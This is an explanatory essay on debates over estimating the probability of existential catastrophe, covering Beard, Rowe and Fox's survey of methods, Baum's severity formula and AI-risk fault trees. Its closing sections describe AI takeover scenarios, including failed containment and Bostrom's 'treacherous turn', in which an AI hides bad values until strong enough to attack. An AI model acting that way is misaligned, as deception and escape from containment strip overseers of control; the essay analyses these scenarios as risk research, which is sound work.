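# Seth Baum's Reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox on Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe

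## The survey of methods by Beard, Rowe and Fox

In 2020 the journal *Futures* published three papers on how to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, which here means the collapse of civilisation or anything worse, including human extinction. The first, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2019), surveyed ten methods for making such estimates. SJ Beard and Thomas Rowe were both researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), wrote a reply, and Beard, Rowe and Fox responded in July 2020 with a short rejoinder, *Existential Risk Assessment*.

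Baum called the survey excellent when he announced his reply, which he presented as building on it. The rejoinder opens by welcoming the reply and declares broad agreement. Neither side wanted researchers to stop estimating, though both thought some estimates were not worth having.

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires, but this method doesn't work for the collapse of global civilisation, which has never happened. Baum also noted, in GCRI's announcement of *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, that the most severe catastrophes have no precedent. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in the reprint of the survey in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, add that the historical record would be misleading even if it were longer. A catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to observe it, so survivors will find no such catastrophe in their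 past whether the danger was large or small. Researchers call this the anthropic shadow.

Short records also give misleading estimates for less severe events. Suppose that asteroids of a certain size strike with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of observations will most likely include no strike (the chance of none is 0.996 to the hundredth power, about 67%), and an analyst who relies on the count will underestimate the risk. Gordon Woo, whose work the survey draws on, recommends adding near misses to the record for this reason.

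If no frequency is available, what does a figure such as "5% this century" mean? On the frequentist view a probability reflects how often an outcome occurs over many repetitions, so the figure has little meaning for an event that can happen only once. On the Bayesian view it is a subjective probability: a number expressing how strongly someone believes that the event will happen. The believer starts with a prior probability P(H) for a hypothesis H and, on learning evidence E, moves to

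P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

which is Bayes' theorem. Subjective does not mean beyond criticism, since the believer owes reasons that others can challenge. Bayesian probability dominates the study of existential risk, although frequencies still have a strong hold in public health. It has a cost, too. In most sciences the evidence soon swamps the prior, but evidence about extinction is so thin that the prior keeps much of its weight. Take two invented forecasters who begin at 1% and 20% and then learn something twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. They end at about 2% and 33%, nearly as far apart in proportion as they began.

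### How the survey worked

In 2013, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared methods of estimating extinction risk against nine criteria, including the effort required, transparency and credibility with policymakers. They recommended giving the results of every method to a panel of experts. Rowe and Beard returned to the question in a 2018 working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, which became the survey. They were less interested in how the methods would perform under ideal conditions than in how people had used them.

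The survey is based on a literature review of 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids, volcanoes and artificial intelligence. It covers the probability of these hazards but not their severity. It assumes business as usual, that is, that people will keep reducing each risk about as much as they did when it was estimated. Beard and colleagues suspect that this assumption usually overstates future risk.

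They graded each method on four criteria, using a scale from Very Low to High:

- Rigour: how well the method uses the limited evidence, draws on different kinds of expertise and absorbs new information.
- Uncertainty: whether it lets researchers state how unsure they are, and whether it helps them to notice their own biases.
- Accessibility: whether a small research group has the time and skill to use it.
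- Utility: whether scientists and policymakers find the results credible and can act on them.

### The ten methods

Analytical arguments need no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie developed in several versions. It treats the present as a random moment in the whole of human history, past and future. Gott's version puts the chance that humanity will die out within the next 5,100 years below 2.5%. A random moment has a 2.5% chance of falling in the last 2.5% of history. If humanity is 200,000 years old and the present is such a moment, at most 200,000 / 39 years remain, or about 5,100. Fergus Simpson started from other assumptions and estimated a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Beard and colleagues consider such arguments mainly useful for choosing a prior.

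Four of the methods involve building a model. Extrapolation, the simplest, estimates an annual probability by counting past events and assuming a steady rate. A toy model can be used when the event has no precedent. Some toy models assume that the sizes of events follow a fixed curve, so the rate of enormous epidemics or solar storms can be estimated from a record of small ones. Others multiply the probabilities of the steps in a chain of events.

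Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate of the risk of nuclear war is a chain of this kind, and Rowe and Beard set out its steps. Hellman counted three events in 50 years (0.06 a year) that might have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, and one of them did. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 0.1 to 0.5, and gave the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a probability of 0.0002 to 0.005 a year. Only the first two come from counting, while the other two rest on the personal estimates of people involved in the Cuban crisis, including President Kennedy.

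A fault tree works back from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it, using AND and OR gates to join the events. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the events are independent, and roughly add at an OR gate if the probabilities are small. A Bayesian network replaces the gates with conditional probabilities. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that feed into it, so the network can represent two safeguards that tend to fail together, which a fault tree represents poorly. New evidence about one variable also updates the probabilities of the others. At the time of the survey, nobody had applied Bayesian networks directly to existential risk, though one team had used them to model catastrophic floods in China. The remaining method is to adapt a large existing model, such as those behind the Intergovernmental Panel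 on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. This requires people who know the model intimately, because its builders did not design it for catastrophes and its extreme outputs may result from faults in the model.

The survey also covers methods based on opinion. Asking one expert for an estimate takes the least effort, but it can still be done carefully. Tonn and Stiefel described ways to split a risk into separate threats, or to state how much each piece of evidence shifts one's belief. A few hours of training can also teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably. Beard and colleagues found hardly anyone in the field doing this well.

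Surveys pool many opinions in the hope that individual errors cancel out. The errors cancel only if people judge independently, which is doubtful when the organisers hand out forms at a conference. Multiplying medians can also mislead. For example, three experts might put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives a risk of 25%, but multiplying each expert's two estimates first gives a median risk of 9%.

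The last three methods impose more structure. Weighted aggregation gives some people's estimates more influence than others'. Roger Cooke's version bases the weights on how well people answer test questions with known answers. The Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament with more than 2,000 participants, based them on each person's forecasting record, measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome). Neither approach is easy to apply to existential risk, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions and the project's best forecasters did markedly worse on questions more than a year ahead.

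Enhanced solicitation is meant to improve the judgements themselves. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions over two or more rounds, and between rounds a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons behind them. The newer IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) lets experts argue directly and then submit final estimates in private. The way the interviewer asks questions also matters. David Manheim questioned infectious disease specialists who disputed that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. After he asked them for a fundamental reason why not and had them think through what such a disease would have to be like, only one still called it impossible.

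Finally, prediction markets pay people for correct predictions. A market on human extinction cannot pay out, so Beard, Rowe and Fox suggest betting on near misses instead, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit. However, the forecasting site Metaculus, which awards points rather than money, had a question on extinction by 2100. Rowe and Beard recorded a median answer of 1% from 96 participants in February 2018.

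These are the survey's grades, with the most accessible methods first. An asterisk marks a grade in which the raters had less confidence.

| Method | Accessibility | Rigour | Uncertainty | Utility | Hazards it had been used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | High | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Existential risk in general |
| Extrapolation and toy models | High | Low | Low | Low | Asteroids, volcanoes, space weather, particle physics, pandemics, nuclear war |
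| One expert's opinion | High | Low to Medium | Very Low | Low | Nuclear war, climate, asteroids, existential risk in general |
| Fault trees | Medium* | Medium | Low | Medium* | AI, nuclear war |
| Opinion surveys | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low | Nuclear war, AI, existential risk in general |
| Prediction markets | Medium* | Medium | Low | Low | Existential risk in general |
| Bayesian networks | Low | Medium to High | High | Medium* | Nothing yet |
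| Enhanced solicitation | Low | Medium to High | Medium* | Medium* | Nuclear war, pandemics, existential risk in general |
| Weighted aggregation | Low | Low to Medium | Low | Low | Nothing yet |
| Adapted large models | Very Low | High | High | High | Climate, pandemics, asteroids |

No method wins. Bayesian networks, adapted models and enhanced solicitation do best overall, and all three are hard for a small group to use.

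The grades are informal and pool the views of evaluators who did not always agree, so they are close to an aggregated opinion survey themselves. They also changed a good deal after the working paper, in which Rowe and Beard graded extrapolation High for rigour. In the published survey it is Low. Individual opinion fell from High to Very Low for its handling of uncertainty. Part of this drop reflects a changed definition, because the working paper gave credit to methods that yield a usable answer even when uncertainty is high, and a lone expert can always give one. The definition of rigour changed less, so the lower grade for extrapolation looks more like a change of mind.

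### What was wrong with the existing estimates

One example in the survey is an estimate of how likely a virus is to escape from a laboratory that studies dangerous strains of influenza and start a pandemic. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads widely. American laboratories at biosafety level 3 had recorded four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of wide spread at 5% to 60%. This gave a probability of 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory does this work.

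Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), ran the same multiplication for his own facility at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection in 70,000 person-years. He divided that by ten for airtight cabinets, training and other precautions, then reduced the result by 65% for vaccination and then by 80% for antiviral drugs. That left less than one infection in ten million person-years. He cut the chance of onward spread a hundredfold because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, a hundredfold again for quarantine, and by half because the virus had adapted to ferrets. With ten people working there, Fouchier expected less than one escape with onward transmission in 33 billion years. The two results differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

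Some of that gap is real, since a laboratory with airtight cabinets is presumably safer than the average one. But Fouchier acknowledges that the factor of ten is an assumption, because nobody has measured what each precaution achieves. The multiplication also treats the safeguards as independent, although prompt drug treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If nobody notices, both fail and a factor of 500 disappears. The survey does not raise this objection, though a Bayesian network can represent this sort of dependence, unlike a chain of multiplied numbers.

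Estimates for other hazards had milder versions of the same problem. Jeffrey Love compared two estimates of how often extreme solar storms recur and concluded that the probability lay "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Hellman left the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 out of the count of possible triggers to avoid seeming alarmist.

About 30 of the 66 sources in the review (45%) relied at least in part on someone's opinion, without direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments. (The survey counts 67 claims but bases this percentage on 66 sources.) They included every source on AI, even the fault-tree work that Baum contributed to, which needed opinion to supply its numbers. Expert judgement is a respectable method that many sciences use when data are short, but Beard and colleagues were bothered by how casually people had collected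 it. One of the AI estimates, a 5% chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, came from an informal poll of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who ran the poll, advised taking the results with a grain of salt.

Beard and colleagues complain that researchers kept citing weak estimates when better ones existed, a problem they call more important than their comparison of methods. They give examples but no count. Robert Decker's estimate for supervolcanic eruptions circulated widely among existential-risk researchers, although many volcanologists think it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower. Several authors cited an estimate based on the apparent absence of alien life from a 2006 working paper by Robert Pisani, which he never published and which is not available online. Rowe and Beard add that a prominent 2015 report by Dennis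 Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation took its probability for unknown risks from the Oxford poll alone.

The meaning of an estimate can also change when other people cite it. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds were no better than fifty-fifty that "our present civilization on earth" would survive the century. In notes of a 2013 conversation with Baum, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013), the figure appears as a 50% chance that humanity will survive, and Baum objects that it is sensitive to many poorly characterised details. Beard, Rowe and Fox also list Rees's estimate under human extinction.

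The working paper explains some of this well. Rowe and Beard say a probability can be used to predict an event, to rank risks, or to coordinate people, for instance by giving them a placeholder that everyone can accept. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change contains a figure of about 10% for human extinction by the end of the century. On their reading, Stern was calculating how much future costs should count today, and he chose the figure to justify the highest discount rate that seemed defensible. A reader who sees it outside that calculation will mistake it for a forecast.

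### Recommendations

Beard and colleagues wanted more structured expert elicitation, in which experts give probability judgements through a set procedure, often with training, discussion and several rounds. They suggested starting with any update of the Pamlin and Armstrong report and with AI, where unstructured surveys were the norm. They recognised that organisers can pick a biased panel, that participants may drift towards agreement to avoid conflict, and that open discussion sometimes pushes a group towards the views of its most extreme members. They still judged structured elicitation the best way to combine knowledge from several disciplines when nobody knows very much.

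Beard, Rowe and Fox also ask researchers to write down how they reached a number and how unsure they are of it, which would take little effort. They say the main obstacle is reputation, because an author who admits uncertainty looks less credible and one who sets out the reasoning gives critics something to attack. They recommend the IPCC's approach, which reports probability and confidence separately. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while a phrase such as "medium confidence" describes how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. Estimates for asteroids and AI could then have the same probability but very different levels of confidence.

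Beard, Rowe and Fox disagreed with Tonn and Stiefel on one point, the proposal to give every method's results to one panel. They thought this would blur the differences that make the methods valuable, and that the extra work might discourage researchers from doing studies at all. They preferred that each group choose the method that suits its question and resources.

Beard and colleagues still favor quantification, arguing that nobody can set priorities among risks, or weigh one risk against another, without it. Their examples of good practice include the work of Anthony Barrett and Baum on nuclear war. In 2013 Barrett, Baum and Kelly Hostetler used a fault tree to estimate the yearly probability of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their 90% range was 0.001% to 7%, with the top 7,000 times the bottom. Rowe and Beard argue that policymakers should not dismiss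 the risk because the estimate is so uncertain. If careful work cannot rule out 7% a year, they reason, the risk deserves more attention than dangers known to be much smaller. However, the range is for the outbreak of war, and most of the existential risk comes from nuclear winter, which only some nuclear wars would cause.

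## How the probability of catastrophe depends on severity

Baum's first argument in the reply concerns severity, which the survey left aside. He writes the probability of existential catastrophe from an event as

P(EC) = P1 × P2,

where P1 is the probability of the initial event and P2 is the probability that the event, if it happens, does enough harm to count. Call the severity of the event S and the severity threshold, the least harm that counts as an existential catastrophe, ST. Then

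P2 = P(S ≥ ST).

Baum kept the survey's threshold, the collapse of civilisation. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) usually defines a global catastrophe the same way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, the chance of a nuclear war this century is 0.2 and the chance that such a war would bring down civilisation is 0.05. The probability of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%, so quoting the 20% as the existential risk would overstate it by a factor of 20.

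P2 is the probability that the event would be severe enough to reach the threshold for catastrophe. Suppose two hazards each kill a tenth of humanity on average. The first always kills exactly a tenth, while the second has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one. If the threshold is the death of half of humanity, P2 is 0 for the first hazard and 0.1 for the second. An analyst therefore needs the whole distribution of possible severities to calculate P2, not just the average.

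### Studying the survivors

Estimating P1 is ordinary risk analysis, using event counts and fault trees. P2 depends on how well the survivors cope, and Baum says estimating it takes a rather different sort of analysis.

That analysis is still incomplete for nuclear winter. Baum (2024) reports in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* that a 1983 study with a one-dimensional model of the atmosphere found cooling of up to 35°C in the middle latitudes, while later three-dimensional models found around 10°C. The main danger to people is crop failure, but detailed crop modelling has mostly covered smaller wars, and hardly anyone has studied the effects on economies and governments. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that a typical nuclear winter would be an existential catastrophe, since people in New Zealand and parts of Australia could survive and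 might keep their technology. Baum objects that Ord ignores how much of this technology depends on global supply chains, a disagreement that better estimates of the chance of war would not settle.

The same gap exists even for asteroids, probably the best understood of these hazards. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold*, argued that uncertainty about the human consequences leaves the risk poorly understood. The studies Baum reviewed dealt mainly with physical and environmental effects and omitted some human consequences, including the possibility that a government mistakes an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliates.

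Baum thinks this uncertainty is a reason for more caution because, as he argues mathematically in his 2024 paper, a wider spread of possible severities tends to put more of the distribution above the threshold. If severity follows a bell curve and the threshold lies two standard deviations above the mean, P2 is about 2%. Doubling the standard deviation puts the threshold one standard deviation above the mean, and P2 rises to about 16%.

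More uncertainty about severity raises P2 here because the threshold lies above the middle of the curve. If the expected severity is already past the threshold, more uncertainty lowers P2. This applies to runaway AI and high-energy physics disasters, which Baum names as cases where total destruction would be unavoidable.

### When the threshold is uncertain

The formula treats ST as a single number, but nobody knows how many deaths or how much lost industry it would take to bring civilisation down. Suppose that two thresholds are equally likely, and that the war in the example would pass the lower one with probability 0.2 and the higher one with probability 0.02. Then

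P2 = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11,

and the probability of existential catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.022, more than double the earlier figure.

This extends Baum's formula without refuting it. P2 is still the probability that severity reaches the threshold, but now both quantities are uncertain. Baum would probably agree, since he had already written about the threshold in the asteroid paper. Keeping the two uncertainties separate is still useful because it lets an analyst see where the risk comes from. Here the lower threshold contributes 0.02 of the 0.022. An analyst who had picked one threshold would have reported either 0.04 or 0.004, without showing that the choice mattered.

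How probability depends on severity matters in practice. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) discusses an estimate that asteroids kill 91 people a year on average. Very rare, very large impacts account for most of that average, and about half of it comes from impacts above the global catastrophe threshold. The calculation assumed a threshold well below the best estimate at the time, which was an asteroid three kilometres across.

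### Slow catastrophes and simultaneous ones

Baum's abstract names two complications, catastrophes that unfold at different speeds and several catastrophes at once.

The formula suits an event with a clear beginning, such as a war or an impact. Climate change has already begun, so P1 is 1 and the estimate depends entirely on P2. The time limit is also hard to apply to a slow catastrophe. If emissions this century lead to a collapse in 2150, it is unclear whether an estimate of the risk "this century" includes that collapse.

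It is also unclear whether slower change helps. Baum notes in the 2024 paper that gradual change may be easier to adapt to, but people may also have less motivation to adapt. The effects of warming last for centuries, while the climate recovers relatively quickly after a nuclear winter.

Several catastrophes at once are a bigger problem for anyone who estimates each hazard separately and adds the results. The sum double-counts futures in which two hazards each cause a catastrophe, though this hardly matters when the probabilities are small. Hazards that change each other's severity cause a larger error. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) work through an example in *Double Catastrophe*.

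In their scenario, governments respond to global warming by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which might cost as little as several billion dollars a year. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the spraying stops while greenhouse gas levels are high, temperatures rise by around 2°C per decade, ten times the rate when the paper was written. Governments would have strong reasons to prevent this, so an interruption looks unlikely on its own.

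But a pandemic or a nuclear war could destroy the ability to continue the programme. To stop a programme run by a broad coalition of countries, the disaster would have to be worse than the Second World War, which left the United States and other countries with plenty of industry. The survivors would be farming with little fuel or fertiliser while the climate changed quickly. They might not know which crops to plant or have the right seeds. Baum and colleagues could not rule out the permanent loss of advanced civilisation, or even extinction.

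An example with invented numbers shows what a hazard-by-hazard sum misses. Suppose the threshold is the permanent loss of advanced civilisation, and climate change without spraying has a 1% chance of causing it. There is also a 5% chance of a pandemic large enough to stop any spraying. If that pandemic occurs, the survivors have a 10% chance of failing to recover if there was no spraying to interrupt, and a 40% chance if there was.

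| | Climate change | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spraying | 1% | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Spraying, each hazard estimated separately | about 0 | 5% × 10% = 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Spraying, hazards estimated together | about 0 | 5% × 40% = 2% | 2% |

Spraying raises the risk by a third, although it would seem to cut the risk by two thirds if one looked only at the separate estimates. If the pandemic were less likely, spraying would lower the risk. Whether to spray therefore depends on the probability of catastrophes unrelated to the climate, a conclusion Baum and colleagues also reach algebraically.

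They did not estimate the probabilities, and they admit that one of their assumptions is questionable. A world that had avoided the worst of the warming might be stronger when the pandemic came, so the double catastrophe need not be worse than the single one. Hazards can also offset each other. For example, smoke from a nuclear war could cool an overheated planet.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make the general objection that it is simplistic to add up the predicted impacts of a list of hazards and ask whether the total would kill everyone, because hazards interact with one another and with weaknesses in society. They would rather ask how, and by how much, a given process raises the overall chance of extinction. Baum's formula can accommodate these interactions if P2 depends on what else is happening at the time, but then no hazard has a single P2 that an analyst can look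 up.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The double catastrophe paper sets its threshold at the permanent loss of advanced civilisation, which is higher than the survey's threshold. By the survey's definition, a pandemic bad enough to stop the spraying might already be an existential catastrophe before any warming started. It would then contribute the full 5% with or without geoengineering, and the second catastrophe would not change the probability.

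In the first of three points in the rejoinder, Beard and colleagues are concerned that terms like "existential catastrophe" can have both normative and non-normative definitions. A non-normative definition describes what happens, such as a quarter of the population dying, while a normative one includes a judgement of how bad it is, such as humanity losing most of what made its future worth having.

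Non-normative definitions vary a good deal. The thresholds Baum lists include the deaths of 10% of the population, 25% of the population and one billion people. The next table applies some possible thresholds to the war in the first example, which has a 20% chance of occurring. The values of P2 are again invented.

| Threshold | P2 | P1 × P2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people die | 0.3 | 6% |
| 25% of people die | 0.15 | 3% |
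| Civilisation collapses | 0.05 | 1% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 0.001 | 0.02% |

The risk varies by a factor of 300 across the rows, although the war is the same in each. Ordering the rows by severity requires an assumption, because collapse and deaths are different scales. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, defines collapse as a large loss of cultural and technological development, which need not involve a large fall in population.

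Normative definitions are harder to pin down. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares definitions based on extinction, on lost value, on lost expected value and on lost potential. Only the first is purely descriptive, and Greaves finds it too narrow, since it leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a collapse from which advanced civilisation never recovers. On the version based on expected value, an event is an existential catastrophe if

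loss of expected value from the event > α × loss of expected value from immediate extinction,

where α is "a large fraction". Greaves says that 90% would do, but that 50% would also be reasonable.

So α serves as ST. If survivors of a collapse have a 30% chance of recovering fully and a 70% chance of never recovering, and failing to recover is as bad as extinction, then the collapse destroys 70% of the expected value. It is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. If every collapse in the war example were like this and none led to extinction, the risk of existential catastrophe would be 1% with α at 50% and zero with α at 90%.

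One way to avoid this problem is to use no cut-off. Baum weights each catastrophe by its long-term loss of expected value divided by the loss from extinction, which is essentially the ratio that Greaves compares with α. The collapse above would count as 0.7 of an extinction. This keeps information that would be lost with a threshold, but the weights are very uncertain. Nick Bostrom and Ord have argued briefly that survivors would very likely recover, while a more detailed study by Baum and others was less optimistic.

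Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Baum calls this unreasonably extreme because, read literally, it excludes any event that leaves a chance of recovery, however small. He gives the example of Ord's discussion of 20°C of warming. Some coasts and high ground would stay cool enough to live in, so Ord does not see heat stress as an existential risk, even though civilisation might well collapse. Greaves likewise rejects a definition on which a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not count as an existential catastrophe. But Greaves notes that Ord alludes to a similar case, so Baum's reading is probably stricter than Ord intended.

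Cremer and Kemp object to defining existential risk by lost value, because this ties the research to one group's idea of a good future. They point out that under Bostrom's influential definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They also complain that nobody has specified how much value must be lost, or how likely the loss must be to last. They want researchers to study the probability of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having.

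Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition is better overall, but suggests something similar in practice, which is to keep the term evaluative and analyse particular events in less value-laden terms. This seems right for anyone estimating P2. Experts who disagree about how much damage civilisation can survive disagree about a fact, so it makes sense to average their thresholds, as in the earlier example. But if they disagree about whether a world without industry would be a catastrophe, the average of their answers is not the probability of any particular event. The survey's threshold mostly avoids this problem, although choosing collapse as the threshold still requires a value judgement.

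Readers also need to know which severity threshold an author used. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp note that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction.

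## Whether better estimates must cost more, and what AI risk models show

Baum's second argument in the reply is that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. Baum found this pattern among the survey's ten methods and concluded that better analysis will generally require a larger investment.

In the survey's grades, the less accessible methods are mostly the more rigorous ones. Of the 45 possible pairs of methods, 36 differ in accessibility, and in 32 of those the less accessible method has the higher grade for rigour. All four exceptions involve weighted aggregation, which is hard to use but gets only Low to Medium for rigour, below surveys that simply average the answers.

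Nobody has a good basis for choosing the weights in weighted aggregation, and extra work doesn't help much if the necessary information doesn't exist. In other fields, several studies have found that weighting experts by their answers to test questions works better than simple averaging, but there is no such test for extinction. Beard and colleagues considered having experts rate one another, though such ratings often mean little. They also considered asking the same question twice and favouring experts who give consistent answers, but this would penalise anyone who had changed their mind because of new evidence.

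Ten informal grades are weak evidence for a general rule. The same evaluators graded both accessibility and rigour, so a shared belief that difficult methods are better could account for some of the pattern. Baum's conclusion is still plausible, because a team with a large budget can do everything a team with a small budget can do, and more.

### Cheap improvements

In the rejoinder, Beard and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but say the field could easily improve on both. These claims are compatible because Baum's trade-off applies only to researchers who are already getting the most out of their effort, and the survey found many who weren't.

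In their survey, Beard and colleagues suggest some easy ways to improve estimates. They think splitting a risk into parts and writing down the reasoning may even make an estimate easier to reach. They also cite a study in which one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved people's forecasts.

Other improvements need only some arithmetic. Multiplying the low ends of several ranges together, and then the high ends, overstates the uncertainty, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest. Hellman's estimate of the risk of nuclear war multiplied two factors that each ran from 0.1 to 0.5, so the top of the final range was 25 times the bottom. If the errors in the two factors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the top of the final range need only be about 10 times the bottom (5 to the power √2) for it to be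 as likely to contain the true value as each factor's range is. The correction would be smaller if whoever overestimated one factor had probably overestimated the other.

### A fault tree without numbers

AI is a useful test of Baum's argument because every AI estimate in the survey relied on opinion, which left plenty of room for more careful work. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had already built a fault tree called ASI-PATH. It concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent and able to take over the world. A catastrophe then requires six conditions, all of which must hold:

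1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
2. Someone creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities to these conditions because many were highly uncertain, and they judged that rigorous numbers would take far more research than one paper allowed. They wanted someone to do that research, and thought the diagram was already useful for showing where people could intervene.

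It would be a lot of work. Condition 4 alone covers three approaches to making the AI's goals safe, each of which can fail in five ways, either before or during the AI's self-improvement. That makes 30 entries, and encouraging safety research could affect each of them differently.

Barrett and Baum were also unsure how some of the entries fit together. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI. If any one of these is enough for safety, the developers fail only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate. If all four are necessary, the developers fail when any one of them fails, which calls for an OR gate. Barrett and Baum marked the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure had an independent 50% chance of failing, for example, the chance of overall failure would be about 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate.

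Even the six main conditions give very different answers after modest changes to the inputs. These figures are illustrative and assume that the conditions are independent:

- With each condition at 0.8, the probability of catastrophe is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.
- With each condition at 0.5, it is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016.

An analyst who thinks each condition is fairly likely therefore estimates a risk about 17 times as high as someone who gives each condition a 50% chance.

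The conditions probably aren't independent, however. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control, in which case each condition has a probability of 0.8, and a 50% chance that it is easy to control, in which case each has a probability of 0.2. Each condition still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the probability that all six hold is

0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.13,

which is about eight times the answer under independence. Dependence can also lower the risk. For example, early signs that superintelligence is possible might lead developers to work harder on containment. An analyst can handle both cases by estimating each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, but those are harder questions to answer.

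### The disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) put numbers into the fault tree. They used a published disagreement between Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of such a catastrophe, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was more optimistic. The disagreement bears on three of the six conditions.

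Bostrom warned that containment could fail through a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough. Goertzel thought an AI of middling intelligence would find it too hard to keep up the deception, so it would reveal its bad values while people could still shut it down.

They also disagreed about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom argued that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to build than one with human values. Goertzel thought that AI could learn human values the way it learns other complicated things, though with more difficulty.

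Bostrom expected an AI to protect its existing goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants to. Goertzel suggested that superintelligent minds might converge on universal values, which could be acceptable to humans.

Baum and colleagues translated each position into a probability and then weighted the positions by how plausible they found them:

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted probability |
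|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |

They set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience. Multiplying the weighted probabilities gives a risk of about 0.25. The risk is 0.51 with Bostrom's positions alone, 0.1 with Goertzel's alone, and 0.26 with equal weights.

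Baum and colleagues say they made these estimates "with little effort" and mainly for illustration. They thought 0.25 was probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, partly because people might never create a seed AI. They had also assumed that either Bostrom or Goertzel was right on each question. Under other views, the probability could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

The equal-weight figure also depends on independence, meaning that Bostrom's being right about one question is no evidence that he is right about the others. If instead one of the two is right about everything, and each is equally likely to be that one, the risk is the average of 0.51 and 0.1, or about 0.31.

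Still, even a rough model can show which disagreements matter. Reversing the weights on containment raises the risk only from 0.25 to 0.29, because the two positions are just 0.1 apart. Reversing the weights on whether the AI makes its own goals safe cuts the risk to 0.15. For anyone who accepts the other inputs, learning whether AI values converge would therefore be more useful than learning whether an AI can hide bad values.

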